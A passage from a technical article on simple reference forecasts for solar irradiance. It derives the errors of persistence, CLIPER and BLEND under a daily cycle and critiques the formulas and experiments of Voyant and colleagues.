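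Swapping the two hours in the example shows how the afternoon differs from the morning. The forecaster now issues a forecast at noon for 15:00. The noon figures are unchanged, the old 09:00 figures now describe 15:00, and r is still 0.5. Persistence has the same error in both directions, 347 for raw readings and 174 for anomalies, because the formula is symmetric. But hourly climatology has an RMSE of only 120 in the afternoon, since readings vary less at 15:00 than at noon. To beat climatology, persistence of the anomaly needs a correlation above 0.30 in the morning and above 0.83 in the afternoon, so an r of 0.5 is enough only in the morning.

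A daily cycle in r can mislead in a similar way even if the mean and spread stay constant through the day. Suppose r over three hours is 0.3 in the morning and 0.8 in the afternoon. The average, 0.55, is above the one-half that persistence needs to beat climatology, but in the morning the squared error of persistence is 40% higher than climatology's.

For raw irradiance, the changing mean causes most of the persistence error, so a model can easily beat a baseline that doesn't correct for it, even with little skill at forecasting weather. The cycles in variance and correlation matter most after the mean has been corrected for. Dividing irradiance by a clear-sky curve shrinks the cycles in both mean and variance. When Voyant and colleagues tested their 2022 methods on wind speed and temperature, they had to divide by a trend estimated from the data instead, which brought the series closer to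 stationary but not all the way.

### Where the theory comes from

The mathematics of series with periodic statistics is older than the solar industry. *Minimax Estimation Problem for Periodically Correlated Stochastic Processes* (2025) credits E. G. Gladyshev with starting the field, although Gardner and colleagues list two earlier Russian papers, by Gudzenko and Lebedev, from 1959. Gladyshev's 1961 paper dealt with sequences, meaning readings at regular intervals. His 1963 paper, *Periodically and Almost Periodically Correlated Random Processes with a Continuous Parameter* (under the spelling Gladyšev), covered series in continuous time and listed his affiliation as the Institute of Atmospheric Physics of the USSR Academy of Sciences.

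Research in English developed largely independently and began with a different problem. In *Characterization of cyclostationary random signal processes*, Gardner and Franks (1975) were interested in communication and control systems, where samplers, scanners and modulators repeat the same operation and leave a periodic pattern in the signal. Engineers choose the periods of these devices, whereas the periods in atmospheric data, as Gardner and colleagues note, come from the Earth's rotation and orbit.

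A half-hourly record can be split into 48 series, one for each half-hour of the day, so that one contains every 09:00 reading and another every 09:30 reading. The original record is periodically correlated with a period of one day exactly when these 48 series are jointly stationary, that is, when their means, variances and the correlations between them do not change from day to day. Gardner and colleagues trace this result, the most useful one for forecasting, to Gladyshev's 1961 paper. It justifies estimating m and s by averaging over the 09:00 readings, and r by correlating the 09:00 series with the noon series.

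The method also needs a known, fixed period. The day qualifies, provided the record doesn't switch to summer time, but the time of sunrise changes. At middle latitudes it shifts by about 45 minutes to an hour during March, so a March average for the half-hour around dawn mixes dark readings with light ones and exaggerates the natural spread. The year is also not a whole number of days, so the daily and yearly cycles never realign exactly. Gladyshev called this wider class of series "almost periodically correlated" in a 1963 paper.

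The other requirement is a record that covers enough cycles. A stationary series needs one mean, one standard deviation and one correlation for each horizon. A half-hourly record with a daily cycle needs 48 of each, and treating each month separately raises the total to 1,728 numbers for a single horizon. Many of these describe the night and are zero or undefined. Gardner and colleagues add that reliable estimates depend on the series having an effectively finite memory, so that distant days provide new information.

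Three Junes contain 90 noon readings, but if weather stays correlated for three or four days, those are equivalent to only about 25 independent ones. In the example, the standard error of the noon mean is then about 200/√25, or 40 W/m², and the standard error of the correlation is roughly (1 − 0.5²)/√25, or 0.15.

Errors of that size don't change the conclusion about raw persistence at noon. The mean rises by 300 W/m², with a standard error of about 35, and even with a perfect correlation, raw persistence could be the better baseline only if the rise were less than 183. The conclusion about anomalies is much less certain, because the estimated correlation of 0.5 is little more than one standard error above the threshold of 0.3. Three Junes of data could easily lead to the wrong choice of baseline.

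## Simple forecasts that allow for the daily cycle

In the worked example, a forecaster at 09:00 predicts the irradiance at noon. The average rises from 350 W/m² at 09:00 to 650 W/m² at noon, the standard deviation rises from 120 to 200 W/m², and the correlation between the two readings is 0.5. Simple persistence has an RMSE of 347 W/m², while forecasting the noon average has an RMSE of 200 W/m². A corrected form of persistence is therefore worth using here only if its RMSE is below 200 W/m².

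Most of the corrections turn the 09:00 reading X into a noon forecast with a straight line, a + b·X. The variance of the error is then s'² − 2brss' + b²s². Completing the square in b, and adding the square of the average error, gives

MSE = (average error)² + s'²(1 − r²) + s²(b − b\*)², with b\* = rs'/s

The middle term is 30,000 in the example, so no straight-line forecast can have an RMSE below 173 W/m². The last term is the error added by carrying forward too much or too little of the morning's departure from its average. Here b\* is 0.83, so a 09:00 reading 100 W/m² above average should raise the noon forecast by 83 W/m². Simple persistence uses b = 1, which is close to b\*. Its error comes mainly from the first term, where an average error of 300 W/m² contributes 90,000.

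### Multiplying by a ratio

Smart persistence multiplies the reading by the ratio of clear-sky irradiance at the forecast hour to clear-sky irradiance at the hour of the reading. The ratio of the averages, 650/350 or about 1.86, can replace it here and brings the average error to zero.

But the multiplication also magnifies the anomaly. If the morning is 120 W/m² brighter than average, the noon forecast is 223 W/m² above average, when the best estimate is 100 above. The last term of the formula grows to about 15,100 and the RMSE is 212 W/m², slightly worse than forecasting the noon average. Scaling up would be right if anomalies grew in proportion to the mean and persisted fully until noon. In the example, their spread grows by a factor of 1.67, but because the correlation is 0.5, only half of the enlarged anomaly is predictable.

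A different ratio wouldn't help much. The best single multiplier, 1.75, gives an RMSE of 209. A forecast that can only multiply has to scale the mean and the anomaly by the same number, but the best number is different for each.

A real clear-sky curve may also leave some average error, because it accounts for the sun's movement but not for cloud, which can have its own daily cycle. The clear-sky values used earlier rise by a factor of 1.4, from 500 W/m² at 09:00 to 700 W/m² at noon. The averages in the example rise by a larger factor, as they would at a site with frequent morning fog, so smart persistence would be 160 W/m² too low on average, with an RMSE of 245 W/m².

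Smart persistence does well in the afternoon. From noon to 15:00, with the averages and spreads reversed, the multiplier is 0.54, so it shrinks the anomaly instead of magnifying it. The RMSE is 114, against 120 for the 15:00 average and 174 for persistence of the anomaly. A test over whole days would average the morning and afternoon results and hide the difference between them.

For wind, scaling can add more error than it removes. At the site where the average speed rises from 7 to 8 metres per second with a standard deviation of 3 throughout, simple persistence has an RMSE of 3.16 metres per second if the correlation has fallen to 0.5. Multiplying the forecast by 8/7 removes the average error of 1 but raises the RMSE to 3.24.

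Dividing by the reference curve is also impossible at night and unreliable just after sunrise, when a small error in the clear-sky value can double or halve the index. A forecast issued before dawn therefore needs a different method.

### Adding a difference

Anomaly persistence adds the current anomaly to the average for the target hour, so the forecast is m' + (X − m). Its RMSE of 174 is almost at the floor of 173 because carrying the anomaly forward unchanged (b = 1) is close to the ideal b of 0.83. Before dawn, X and m are both zero, so the forecast is the average for the target hour.

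Replacing b = 1 with b\* gives the best linear forecast from a single reading:

m' + r(s'/s)(X − m)

This is the ordinary regression line of noon readings on 09:00 readings. It subtracts the mean at the issue hour, rescales the anomaly to the spread at the target hour, and shrinks it by the correlation. So it uses all five statistics, and the only remaining error comes from weather that the morning reading can't predict.

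The regression line barely improves on anomaly persistence in the morning, but in the afternoon, when b\* is 0.3, it cuts the RMSE from 174 to 104. Anomaly persistence can also predict negative irradiance, which is impossible. After a noon reading of 150 W/m², which is 500 below average, it predicts −150 for 15:00, while the regression line predicts 200.

### CLIPER and its weight

CLIPER mixes the present reading with an average. In a stationary series the mean μ and the standard deviation σ are the same at both times, and the forecast is μ + w(X − μ), with w the weight on the present reading. Its mean squared error is

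MSE = σ²(1 − 2wρ + w²)

where ρ is the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = ρ. The weight on persistence is the autocorrelation, the weight on the mean is 1 − ρ, and the MSE falls to σ²(1 − ρ²).

Dazhi Yang's 2019 note, *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination*, introduced this result to solar forecasting. A reference forecast of the same form for wind power dates from 1998. Voyant and colleagues derived the result differently in their 2022 benchmarks paper. They wrote the future anomaly as a multiple of the present one plus noise, then multiplied both sides by the present anomaly and averaged, which removes the noise term and shows that the multiple equals ρ. CLIPER is therefore a first-order autoregression, a model that predicts a series from its latest value, and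 its one coefficient is the autocorrelation.

For ρ between 0 and 1, CLIPER has a lower RMSE than either persistence or climatology. Its advantage over the better of the two is largest at ρ = 0.5, where both have an RMSE of σ and CLIPER has 0.87σ. The advantage disappears as ρ approaches 0 or 1, because the mixture approaches climatology or persistence respectively.

The derivation assumes a stationary series, but raw irradiance isn't stationary. In the earlier series with a sine-wave mean, stationary CLIPER weighted by the pooled autocorrelation of 0.66 has an RMSE of 184. This is lower than the 202 for persistence but higher than the 120 for the hourly averages alone.

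An obvious repair is to mix the reading with the average for the target hour. The forecast is then wX + (1 − w)m', and minimising its squared error gives

w = rss' / [s² + (m' − m)²]

For noon, w is 12,000/104,400, or 0.11, so the noon average gets 0.89 of the weight. The RMSE is 197, barely better than the 200 of the noon average alone. The regression line's RMSE of 173 shows that the morning reading contains useful information, but this mixture makes little use of it. A typical 09:00 reading is 300 W/m² below a typical noon reading, so any weight on it lowers the average forecast, which keeps the optimal weight small.

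Voyant and colleagues give the same weight in the preprint of their 2026 paper. Their derivation correctly uses the mean at the target hour, but their definition of the forecast uses the mean at the issue hour. A forecast programmed from that definition would mix the 09:00 reading with the 09:00 average, and its RMSE for noon would be 357, worse than simple persistence.

CLIPER works far better on an index than on raw readings. Dividing each reading in the example by the average for its hour gives both hours a mean of 1, with standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.31, so the index is close to stationary across the two hours. Stationary CLIPER moves the 09:00 index halfway back towards 1 and multiplies the result by 650. This halves smart persistence's exaggerated b from 1.86 to 0.93 and lowers the RMSE from 212 to 174.

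The table gives the average error and b for the morning forecast, and the RMSE for both halves of the day. All values except b are in W/m².

| Forecast | Average error, morning | b, morning | RMSE, 09:00 to noon | RMSE, noon to 15:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple persistence | 300 too low | 1 | 347 | 347 |
| Average for the target hour | 0 | 0 | 200 | 120 |
| Smart persistence, ratio of averages | 0 | 1.86 | 212 | 114 |
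| Anomaly persistence | 0 | 1 | 174 | 174 |
| CLIPER on raw readings, hourly mean | 34 too low | 0.11 | 197 | 115 |
| CLIPER on the index | 0 | 0.93 | 174 | 104 |
| Best linear forecast | 0 | 0.83 | 173 | 104 |

CLIPER on the index almost matches the best line in both directions, using one correlation instead of a separate slope for each hour. That is a good argument for the baseline that the 33 reviewers recommended in 2020. However, this result depends on the index having a steady mean. If the index were calculated from the clear-sky values of 500 and 700 W/m² instead of the hourly averages, its mean would be 0.70 at 09:00 and 0.93 at noon. CLIPER with a single average of 0.81 would then have an RMSE of 211 W/m² and be 120 W/m² too low for a typical noon. Using a separate average index for each hour would remove that bias.

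Alonso-Suárez and colleagues compared these baselines on measured irradiance from four sites in the Pampa Húmeda, a humid plain in south-eastern South America. They applied each method to the clear-sky index and scored the forecasts on data from 2020. With hourly data, the combination had a lower RMSE than persistence or climatology at every horizon they tried, and did nearly as well as a regression on the five most recent readings. The published comparison also estimated the weights from 2020, the test year, which favours methods with fitted parameters. Using weights from 2019 instead made only a slight difference, which is unsurprising with so few weights to estimate.

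The ranking changed when they measured the mean absolute error. Plain persistence of the index was then competitive up to about three hours ahead, probably because clear skies often stay clear, and climatology was poor throughout. If the index is 1 and stays at 1, persistence makes no error, while CLIPER with a weight of 0.5 and a mean index of 0.7 forecasts 0.85. Forecasting closer to the mean lowers the squared error because it prevents a few very large misses. Those misses count for less in the absolute error, so the small errors it adds on clear days matter more.

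Another way to moderate persistence is to average the last n values of the index. *Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images* (2020) places this method between persistence and climatology, since n = 1 is plain persistence and a very large n is close to climatology. The method requires choosing n instead of estimating a correlation, and for any fixed limit on n, climatology is better beyond some horizon. In the Pampa data, averaging nearly matched the combination for about the first hour when the readings were ten minutes apart. With hourly readings, it had no advantage in RMSE at any horizon.

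### More than one reading

The regression line uses one reading. Periodic autoregression extends it to several, with weights that depend on the time of day:

forecast for t+h = μ(t+h) + φ₀(t)·[X(t) − μ(t)] + φ₁(t)·[X(t−1) − μ(t−1)] + …

Here t−1 is the previous reading, and the weights φ repeat every 24 hours. With one term and φ₀ = rs'/s, the formula gives the best line. Fixing φ₀ at 1 gives anomaly persistence, and fixing it at 0 gives hourly climatology. Setting it to m'/m gives smart persistence scaled by the ratio of averages.

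The forecast can also use yesterday's readings. Suppose yesterday's noon reading has a correlation of 0.3 with both today's noon reading and today's 09:00 reading. The best forecast then adds 0.75 times today's 09:00 anomaly and 0.16 times yesterday's noon anomaly to the noon average. Its RMSE is 170, compared with 173 without yesterday's reading. The 09:00 reading already contains much of the information that yesterday's weather provides about today's noon.

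How much older readings help depends on how the correlation decays. In a 2022 paper, Voyant and colleagues proposed ARTU (pronounced "A-R-two"), a two-reading method for stationary series that calculates its weights from the autocorrelations at h and 2h and an estimate of measurement noise. If ρ(2h) equals ρ(h)², as it does when correlation decays exponentially, the second reading adds nothing and ARTU reduces to CLIPER. If instead ρ(h) is 0.5, ρ(2h) is 0.4 and the measurements are noise-free, the best weights on the two anomalies are 0.4 and 0.2, and the RMSE is 2% lower than CLIPER's.

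A forecaster can fit a separate equation for each horizon, called the direct method, or fit one equation for the next half-hour and apply it repeatedly, feeding each forecast back in. For a stationary series with a half-hour correlation of 0.9, applying a model that uses only the latest reading six times gives that reading a weight of 0.9⁶, or 0.53, in the three-hour forecast. The direct method uses the correlation measured at three hours instead. Voyant and colleagues used the direct method, which they say is often the best for solar forecasting, though they note that there is no real consensus.

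The number of weights in the general form grows quickly. With half-hourly data and a full day of past readings as inputs, the model needs 48 weights for each of 48 times of day, or 2,304 for a single forecast horizon.

### Yesterday's value

Cyclic persistence forecasts noon today by repeating noon yesterday. The two readings share a mean and a standard deviation, so the cycles in both drop out of the error without anyone having to estimate them. Nor does it need a clear-sky model. If u is the correlation between the two noons,

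MSE = 2s'²(1 − u)

With u at 0.3, cyclic persistence has an RMSE of 237, far better than simple persistence at 347 but worse than the noon average at 200. It can beat the noon average only if u is above one half, because it relies on a single noisy noon while the average uses many. If the days were independent, repeating yesterday's noon would give an RMSE of 283, and averaging the last ten noons would reduce it to 210.

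Cyclic persistence also ignores this morning's weather. BLEND, from the 2026 paper by Voyant and colleagues, brings it back. Write Y for noon today, Z for noon yesterday and X for the 09:00 reading. The forecast is wX + (1 − w)Z, and its error is

(Y − Z) − w(X − Z)

The weight that minimises the average square of this error is the average of (Y − Z)(X − Z) divided by the average of (X − Z)². Let v be the correlation between yesterday's noon and this morning's 09:00 reading. Expanding both averages gives

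w = [ s'²(1 − u) + ss'(r − v) ] / [ (m' − m)² + s² + s'² − 2vss' ]

The change in the mean appears only in the denominator. Y and Z are both noon readings, so their difference averages zero and the numerator contains only variances and covariances. X and Z come from different hours and differ by 300 W/m² on average, which adds 90,000 to the denominator. The more the mean changes between the issue hour and the target hour, the less weight the present reading should get.

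When u and v are both 0.3, the numerator is 32,800 and the denominator is 130,000, so the best weight on the 09:00 reading is 0.25, which gives an RMSE of 218. BLEND is more accurate than yesterday's noon reading alone but less accurate than the noon average.

This forecast would be more accurate in a steadier climate. If u and v were both 0.6, as they might be where long dry spells alternate with long wet ones, the best weight would be 0.12 and the RMSE would be 174, the same as for anomaly persistence.

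### The simplified weight

Voyant and colleagues prefer a simpler version of BLEND, with a weight on the present reading of

w = ½(1 + r)

For the noon forecast, the simplified rule gives a weight of 0.75, three times the best weight, and an RMSE of 283. Repeating yesterday's noon value would have been more accurate. In this example, any weight above about 0.50 makes the forecast less accurate than a weight of zero, and the simplified rule gives a weight above 0.5 whenever r is positive.

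The cause is the assumptions that Voyant and colleagues make to get from the full formula to ½(1 + r). They assume that the mean and standard deviation are the same at the issue hour and the target hour, and that the two correlations with yesterday, u and v, are equal and negligible. Putting m' = m, s' = s and u = v = 0 into the formula above does give (1 + r)/2. But assuming equal means removes the 90,000 from the denominator, the term that kept the weight low. It also leaves out the largest part of the daily cycle, even though the rule is meant for series with such a cycle.

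It does better over short horizons, where the assumption of equal means is less wrong. For the 09:30 forecast in the example, where r is 0.9, the simplified weight is 0.95. If u and v are again 0.3, the best weight is 0.83. The simplified weight gives an RMSE of 80 and the best weight gives 78, both slightly better than simple persistence at 83. Anomaly persistence has an RMSE of 57.

Even when all the simplified rule's assumptions hold, stationary CLIPER has a lower MSE at every correlation below 1. The rule's MSE is then s²[2 − ½(1 + r)²], which exceeds CLIPER's s²(1 − r²) by ½s²(1 − r)². When the mean is constant and yesterday is uncorrelated with today, yesterday's value is the mean plus noise, while CLIPER uses the mean itself. This result is hard to reconcile with Voyant and colleagues' description of the simplified weight as the limit of what forecasting without training can achieve.

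It is also somewhat unclear which correlation the rule should use. The body of the preprint defines it as the correlation between the present reading and the target, which is 0.5 here. The abstracts of both the preprint and the journal version describe it as the correlation between the current observation and its "phase aligned time lag", which sounds more like the correlation with the same hour yesterday. If that correlation is 0.3, the weight is 0.65 and the RMSE is 261.

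### Errors in the printed formula

The preprint's full formula for the hour-by-hour weight has two errors. In the notation used here, it reads

w = [ (m' − m)² + s'²(1 − u) + ss'(r − v) ] / [ (m' − m)² + s² + s'² + 2vss' ]

The numerator has an extra (m' − m)² that doesn't follow from Voyant and colleagues' own expansion. They list the average products of the readings correctly, and the terms in those products that involve means, mm' − m'² − mm' + m'², sum to zero.

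The last term of the denominator has the wrong sign. It should be −2vss', as in the derivation above and in the preprint's own proof that the squared error has a single minimum. The preprint's formula for a stationary series also follows from the full formula only if the sign is negative. The stationary case can't be used to detect the other error, because the extra term is zero when the means are equal.

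Each version of the weight can be tried on the noon forecast:

| Source of the weight | Weight on the 09:00 reading | RMSE, W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic persistence | 0 | 237 |
| Corrected formula | 0.25 | 218 |
| Simplified rule, correlation with yesterday | 0.65 | 261 |
| Simplified rule, correlation with the target | 0.75 | 283 |
| Full formula as printed | 0.77 | 288 |
| Full formula with only the sign corrected | 0.94 | 332 |
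| Simple persistence | 1 | 347 |

The two errors partly offset each other here, so correcting only the sign makes the forecast worse. The extra term in the numerator is the more harmful error because it reverses the effect of the cycle. As the mean moves further, the printed formula raises the weight towards 1 when it should fall towards 0. It therefore gives the morning reading the most weight at the hours when the change in sunlight has made that reading out of date.

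An error in a printed formula may not be present in the program used for the experiments. The error could have been introduced when the formula was typed up, or the program could find the weight numerically. We therefore can't tell from the algebra alone which formula the published scores for the full version of BLEND reflect. The simplified rule is safer because both errors disappear under its assumptions. But Voyant and colleagues intend readers to reproduce their work from the formulas and pseudocode, and anyone doing so should first derive the weight again.

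### What "training-free" leaves out

BLEND, which Voyant and colleagues call "training-free", needs no optimisation and produces each forecast as a single weighted sum. But the weight includes a correlation that varies with the time of day and must be estimated from past data. Half-hourly forecasts at 12 horizons, from 30 minutes to six hours, need 576 such correlations before any division by season. For their tests on Spanish weather stations, Voyant and colleagues estimated the hourly statistics from two full years of readings.

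That weakens the case for the simplified rule in particular, which is attractive because it forecasts from raw irradiance without a clear-sky model or a table of averages. Calculating its weight already requires each hour's mean, because the correlation r is defined by departures from those means. With those means alone, anomaly persistence would have given an RMSE of 174 at noon instead of 283.

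Simple and cyclic persistence are the only forecasts in this group that need no estimates. BLEND would need none either if its weight were fixed in advance, at 0.25 for example, but no single weight would suit forecasts both half an hour and six hours ahead. Smart persistence relies on a clear-sky model that somebody else has built and tested.

In 2022, Voyant and colleagues set out three conditions for a good reference method. It should work with any kind of data, take no specialist knowledge to apply, and be the most accurate of the methods that meet the first two conditions. The third condition is in tension with the first two, because each extra statistic makes a forecast more accurate only if there are enough data to estimate it.

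The three Junes of data in the example are equivalent to about 25 independent days. Estimating the change in the mean from so few days raises the RMSE of anomaly persistence from 174 to about 178. The regression line also needs an estimated slope, and its RMSE rises from 173 to about 180. Regression would be slightly more accurate if the true values were known, but with this little data it is less accurate than anomaly persistence. Fitting the slope would start to improve the forecast after roughly 75 independent days, or nine Junes. In the afternoon, when an anomaly should shrink to less than a third of its size, three Junes are more than enough for the fitted slope to help.

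## Tests on synthetic signals and on 68 Spanish stations

How these forecasts rank in theory depends on the means, spreads and correlations used in the formulas. Voyant and colleagues compared many of them on 100 artificial series and on irradiance records from 68 weather stations in Spain. *Applied Mathematical Modelling* published the study in September 2026.

### How the artificial series are made

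Each artificial series imitates sunlight under passing cloud. The program builds it in six steps:

1. It computes a cloudless value, 1000 · max(0, sin(2πt/T)), so that half of each period of T steps is day and the other half is a night of zeros.
2. For every step, it draws a random number from a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. It raises any number below 0.2 to 0.2 and lowers any number above 1.1 to 1.1.
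4. It replaces each number with the average of the latest L numbers, so that cloudiness changes gradually.
5. It multiplies the result by a scaling factor A, which is 0.5 in the printed example.
6. It multiplies the cloudless value by this smoothed noise.

In step 3, about 46% of the draws end up at the upper limit and 21% at the lower one, so the noise mostly switches between clear sky and thick cloud until step 4 smooths it. The standard deviation of the noise is 49% of its mean without smoothing (L = 1) and 16% with L = 10.

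A multiplies both the mean and the spread of the noise, although Voyant and colleagues describe it as the noise amplitude. Changing A therefore rescales the whole series without changing any percentage error. Only L controls how cloudy and changeable the artificial sky is.

For each series, the program drew T at random between 10 and 50 steps and L between 1 and 10. The printed example is 5,000 steps long. Voyant and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 series and reached the same conclusions.

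The tests covered horizons of one to nine steps, labelled as hours, but a step is an hour only when the period is 24 steps. If the period stands for a day, one step lasts 29 minutes in a series with T = 50 and 2.4 hours in a series with T = 10. The "9-hour" horizon therefore ranges from 4.3 to 21.6 hours.

### The published ranking

The tests compared the simple rules with three classical methods. Holt–Winters keeps running estimates of the level, slope and repeating pattern of a series, and adds them to make a forecast. Theta combines the present reading with an extrapolated line. The third method, periodic autoregression, used a full cycle of past readings as its inputs.

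Two versions of BLEND let the weight on the present reading vary with the phase, the position within the cycle. One uses the full formula for the weight and the other uses the simplified rule. These two had the lowest errors at one and three steps. Their advantage was statistically significant at one step. At three steps, the two versions did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.86). Smart persistence had the lowest error at six steps and CLIPER at nine, and each was significantly more accurate than cyclic persistence.

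Voyant and colleagues then sorted the methods into three groups across all horizons:

| Group | Methods |
|---|---|
| Best | Both phase-dependent versions of BLEND, smart persistence, cyclic persistence |
| Medium | Phase-dependent CLIPER, Theta, BLEND with one weight for all phases |
| Worst | Simple persistence, stationary CLIPER, periodic autoregression, Holt–Winters |

The p-value of 0.86 is weak evidence that the two BLEND rules are equally accurate. It comes from a Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon test, which compares two sets of errors as if they came from unrelated series, but every method forecast the same 100 series, some of them much rougher than others. The test could miss a rule that was slightly better on nearly every series, because the differences between series would be much larger than its advantage. Comparing the two rules' errors series by series would be more sensitive.

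### What the recipe implies

The symbol printed for the best method at nine steps is the one for stationary CLIPER, but the same page lists stationary CLIPER in the worst group.

The recipe lets us calculate the expected errors. Two averages of L numbers taken h steps apart share L − h numbers, so their correlation is 1 − h/L, falling to zero once h reaches L. Since L is at most 10, present cloudiness is almost useless for a forecast nine steps ahead.

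The next table applies this to a series from the middle of the range, with a period of 30 steps and L = 5. The errors are RMSEs as percentages of the series mean. The calculation favors smart persistence by assuming that the forecaster knows the cloudiness even at night. For simplified BLEND, it uses only yesterday's value whenever the issue time or the target time is dark.

| Forecast | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps |
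|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple persistence | 40 | 100 | 168 | 208 |
| Stationary CLIPER | 40 | 92 | 126 | 119 |
| Cyclic persistence | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Simplified BLEND | 34 | 61 | 62 | 56 |
| BLEND with the best weight for each phase | 28 | 42 | 47 | 48 |
| Smart persistence | 22 | 38 | 49 | 49 |
| CLIPER using the average for the target phase | 25 | 34 | 35 | 35 |

Simple persistence is in the worst-performing group. Three steps are a tenth of this cycle, and the synthetic solar signal changes enough in that time to make the typical error as large as the series mean.

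Stationary CLIPER can't plausibly have had the lowest error at nine steps, because its error is more than twice that of cyclic persistence. Most likely, a misprint dropped the mark for the phase-dependent version. That version could plausibly have the lowest error if it uses the average for the target phase, which is the best available forecast once current cloud conditions no longer help predict later ones. At that point, the RMSE of cyclic persistence is 41% higher than that of the average.

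The misprint would not explain the results at the other horizons, however. Replacing yesterday's value with the phase average turns a BLEND forecast into phase-dependent CLIPER. This would improve any BLEND forecast, because the noise in one cycle is independent of the noise in the cycle before, except in series with very short periods. Phase-dependent CLIPER should therefore have beaten both BLEND rules at every horizon, and smart persistence at six steps, but it finished in the medium group.

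The simplified BLEND rule's success at three steps is also hard to reproduce. With a period of 30, it would beat smart and cyclic persistence at that horizon only if L were 1 or 2, and most of the range of L is larger than that.

One possible cause is that the printed definition of phase-dependent CLIPER mistakenly takes its average from the issue time. A program that repeated this mistake would forecast poorly at long horizons, which could explain the medium ranking but not a win at nine steps. No single version of CLIPER therefore fits all the published results. Voyant and colleagues have released their MATLAB code, which should show which version they ran. For now, the experiment is good evidence against simple persistence on strongly cyclic series, but weak evidence about which of the better rules is best.

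### Why periodic autoregression did badly

The inputs of periodic autoregression include the present reading and the reading one cycle before the target. With all its other weights set to zero, it could reproduce simple persistence, cyclic persistence or any version of BLEND. With enough data and a sound fitting method, it should therefore forecast at least as well as any of them.

The model's low rank is more likely due to having too many weights to estimate well from the data than to the "limited adaptability to cyclic trends" that Voyant and colleagues blame. With a period of 50 steps, the model has 50 weights for each of 50 phases, or 2,500 in total, so a series of 5,000 steps provides only two readings per weight.

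The artificial nights make this worse. For any phase, about half of the inputs are night readings, which are zero in every cycle. Ordinary least squares then has no unique solution, since any weight on a column of zeros fits equally well. Dropping those inputs or penalising large weights handles this, but inverting the matrix without either step can produce wildly inaccurate forecasts.

Sampling error alone would probably not put the method in the worst group. With a period of 50, about 25 useful weights per phase remain after the zeros are removed. Estimating them would raise the RMSE by about 16% if all 100 cycles were available for fitting. Simple persistence is worse than the better rules by far more than that at three steps and beyond.

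The paper is also somewhat unclear about which version of periodic autoregression was tested. Its table of methods gives the model weights that do not change with phase, but an appendix describes weights that do.

An ordinary autoregression ranked second of ten methods on real Spanish data in *On the Importance of Clearsky Model in Short-Term Solar Radiation Forecasting* (Voyant, Despotovic and colleagues, 2025). It was fitted to raw irradiance from 76 stations in the same network, with the same weights at all hours, and typically used the latest 58 half-hourly readings, or a little more than a day. Three years of readings provided more than 50,000 values for estimating those few dozen weights.

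### The station experiment

The stations belong to SIAR, a network that records weather for Spanish agriculture. Voyant and colleagues used half-hourly irradiance and issued a forecast every 30 minutes for each of 12 horizons, from 30 minutes to six hours. They used two full years of data to estimate the hourly statistics and train the models, and a final year for testing. Missing or rejected readings made up less than 5% of the data.

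The synthetic results determined which methods were tested on real data. Holt–Winters, Theta and periodic autoregression were dropped, so any fault in fitting periodic autoregression also kept it from being tested on real data. Simple, cyclic and smart persistence, CLIPER and the phase-dependent BLEND rules were kept. Two trained models were added: an autoregression on the clear-sky index, and an extreme learning machine, a small neural network that uses raw irradiance.

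Neither experiment includes hourly climatology or anomaly persistence, although both are easy to compute from the averages that phase-dependent BLEND already needs. Both were more accurate than BLEND in the worked example for 09:00 to noon. The experiments therefore show how much BLEND improves on persistence, but not whether it makes good use of the hourly statistics.

Voyant and colleagues call the set-up an "incast", which is not a standard forecasting term. They explain it in one place as reconstructing past states from later observations to measure skill in retrospect. Elsewhere they use it to mean running the models without data assimilation, which corrects a model's state with new measurements as they arrive.

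The first explanation most likely refers to an ordinary retrospective test, in which the researchers replay a past year and score each forecast against what happened next. Taken literally, it would mean that the methods use later observations and so aren't forecasting. But the formulas for persistence and BLEND use only the present reading, a reading from the previous day, and statistics from earlier years.

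The clear-sky values may still have included information from after the forecast was made. In their 2025 study, Voyant and colleagues took these values from McClear, which calculates cloudless irradiance from the sun's position and the aerosols, water vapour and ozone in the air. McClear receives its atmospheric data two days after the date they describe, so a forecaster working in real time could not have used those values. If the 2026 test also used McClear, smart persistence and the autoregression on the clear-sky index performed slightly better than they could in operation.

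### How the small neural network works

An extreme learning machine is a neural network with one hidden layer, a set of units that each combine the inputs and pass the result through a curved function. The weights into this layer are set at random and stay fixed. Training fits only the weights from the hidden layer to the forecast, using ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large weights. Most neural networks adjust all their weights over many rounds, but this fit needs only one matrix calculation, so training takes seconds or minutes.

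The networks in the 2025 study had an average of 85 inputs and 430 hidden units. If all 85 inputs were half-hourly readings, they would cover more than 42 hours. They would include the two readings that BLEND combines, the present one and yesterday's for the target hour, along with every reading in between. The network can also adjust the weight on each reading according to the others, for example by giving the present reading more weight after a steady morning.

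The 2025 study presents the network as a way to forecast without a clear-sky model, but its listed inputs include the hour, the season and the clear-sky index from McClear. In the 2026 paper, Voyant and colleagues say they trained the network on raw irradiance without normalising it.

### Results at the stations

The extreme learning machine had the lowest average error at every horizon from 30 minutes to six hours. The rules that allow for the cycle beat their plain versions, by more at longer horizons. Voyant and colleagues plot this as curves without tabulating the values, and describe a consistent gain over classical persistence, "particularly at multi hour horizons".

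The algebra implies a widening gap, because simple persistence ignores the sun's movement and the resulting error grows quickly over the first few hours.

BLEND was not the most accurate method overall. Voyant and colleagues acknowledge that autoregression, the neural network and smart persistence can all do better "under optimized conditions", but they recommend BLEND because it takes little computation, is reproducible and needs no clear-sky model. That makes it a reasonable replacement for raw persistence as a baseline, though anyone with enough data to estimate its weights can also compute stronger baselines.

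BLEND may have had an advantage at the stations that it lacked in the artificial series. If the two years of statistics were pooled by hour alone, the noon average would mix December with June and be wrong in both months, whereas yesterday's noon reading follows the seasons without adjustment. Separate averages for each month would remove most of this advantage, but with two years of data each would use only about 60 days.

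In the 2025 comparison, the advantage of a trained model depended on the horizon. At 30 minutes, the extreme learning machine was not significantly better than an autoregression on the clear-sky index (p = 0.239) or than CLIPER. At three and six hours, it was significantly better than both. Simple methods that account for the sun's movement are therefore competitive half an hour ahead.

Simple persistence ranked last of the ten methods in that study, just below a forecast that assumed a cloudless sky at every hour, regardless of the current reading. Unlike persistence, that forecast accounts for the sun's movement, but it ignores the clouds that persistence carries forward. The ranking combines several horizons and comes from a sunny country, so it doesn't mean that persistence is worse than assuming a clear sky ten minutes ahead, or in a cloudier climate.

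### Limits of the two experiments

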